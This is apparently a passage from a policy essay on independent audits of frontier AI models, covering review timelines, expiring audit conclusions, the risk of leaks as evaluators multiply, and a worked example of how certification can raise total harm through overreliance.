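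Independent procedures also take time. Outside reviewers' access before a release has ranged from none to more than 20 working days, and writing separate estimates or bringing in a second team would take longer. Meanwhile, Krywko (2026) reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind their conclusions and that audits expire when those assumptions no longer hold. This would keep people from relying on outdated conclusions, but a company could need a new audit within weeks.

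Each additional evaluator increases the risk that secrets will leak. If each has a 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak among five evaluators is nearly 10%. The secrets might include a model's weights or a way around its safeguards, so a leak could cause some of the harm the audit was supposed to prevent. Developers can show the most sensitive material to only a few of an evaluator's staff, on the developer's premises, but their colleagues must then take their word for what they saw.

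An audit can also do harm by reassuring people too much. Suppose 10% of models are dangerous, and an audit catches half of those and passes every safe one. Only about 5% of the models that pass are dangerous. But if customers use a certified model three times as much as they would have used an uncertified one, and harm grows in proportion to use, total harm rises by half, because half as many dangerous models are each used three times as much. Although the audit was informative and the auditor may have been honest, the public would have been safer without the certificate unless it had also made clear how much the audit could miss.
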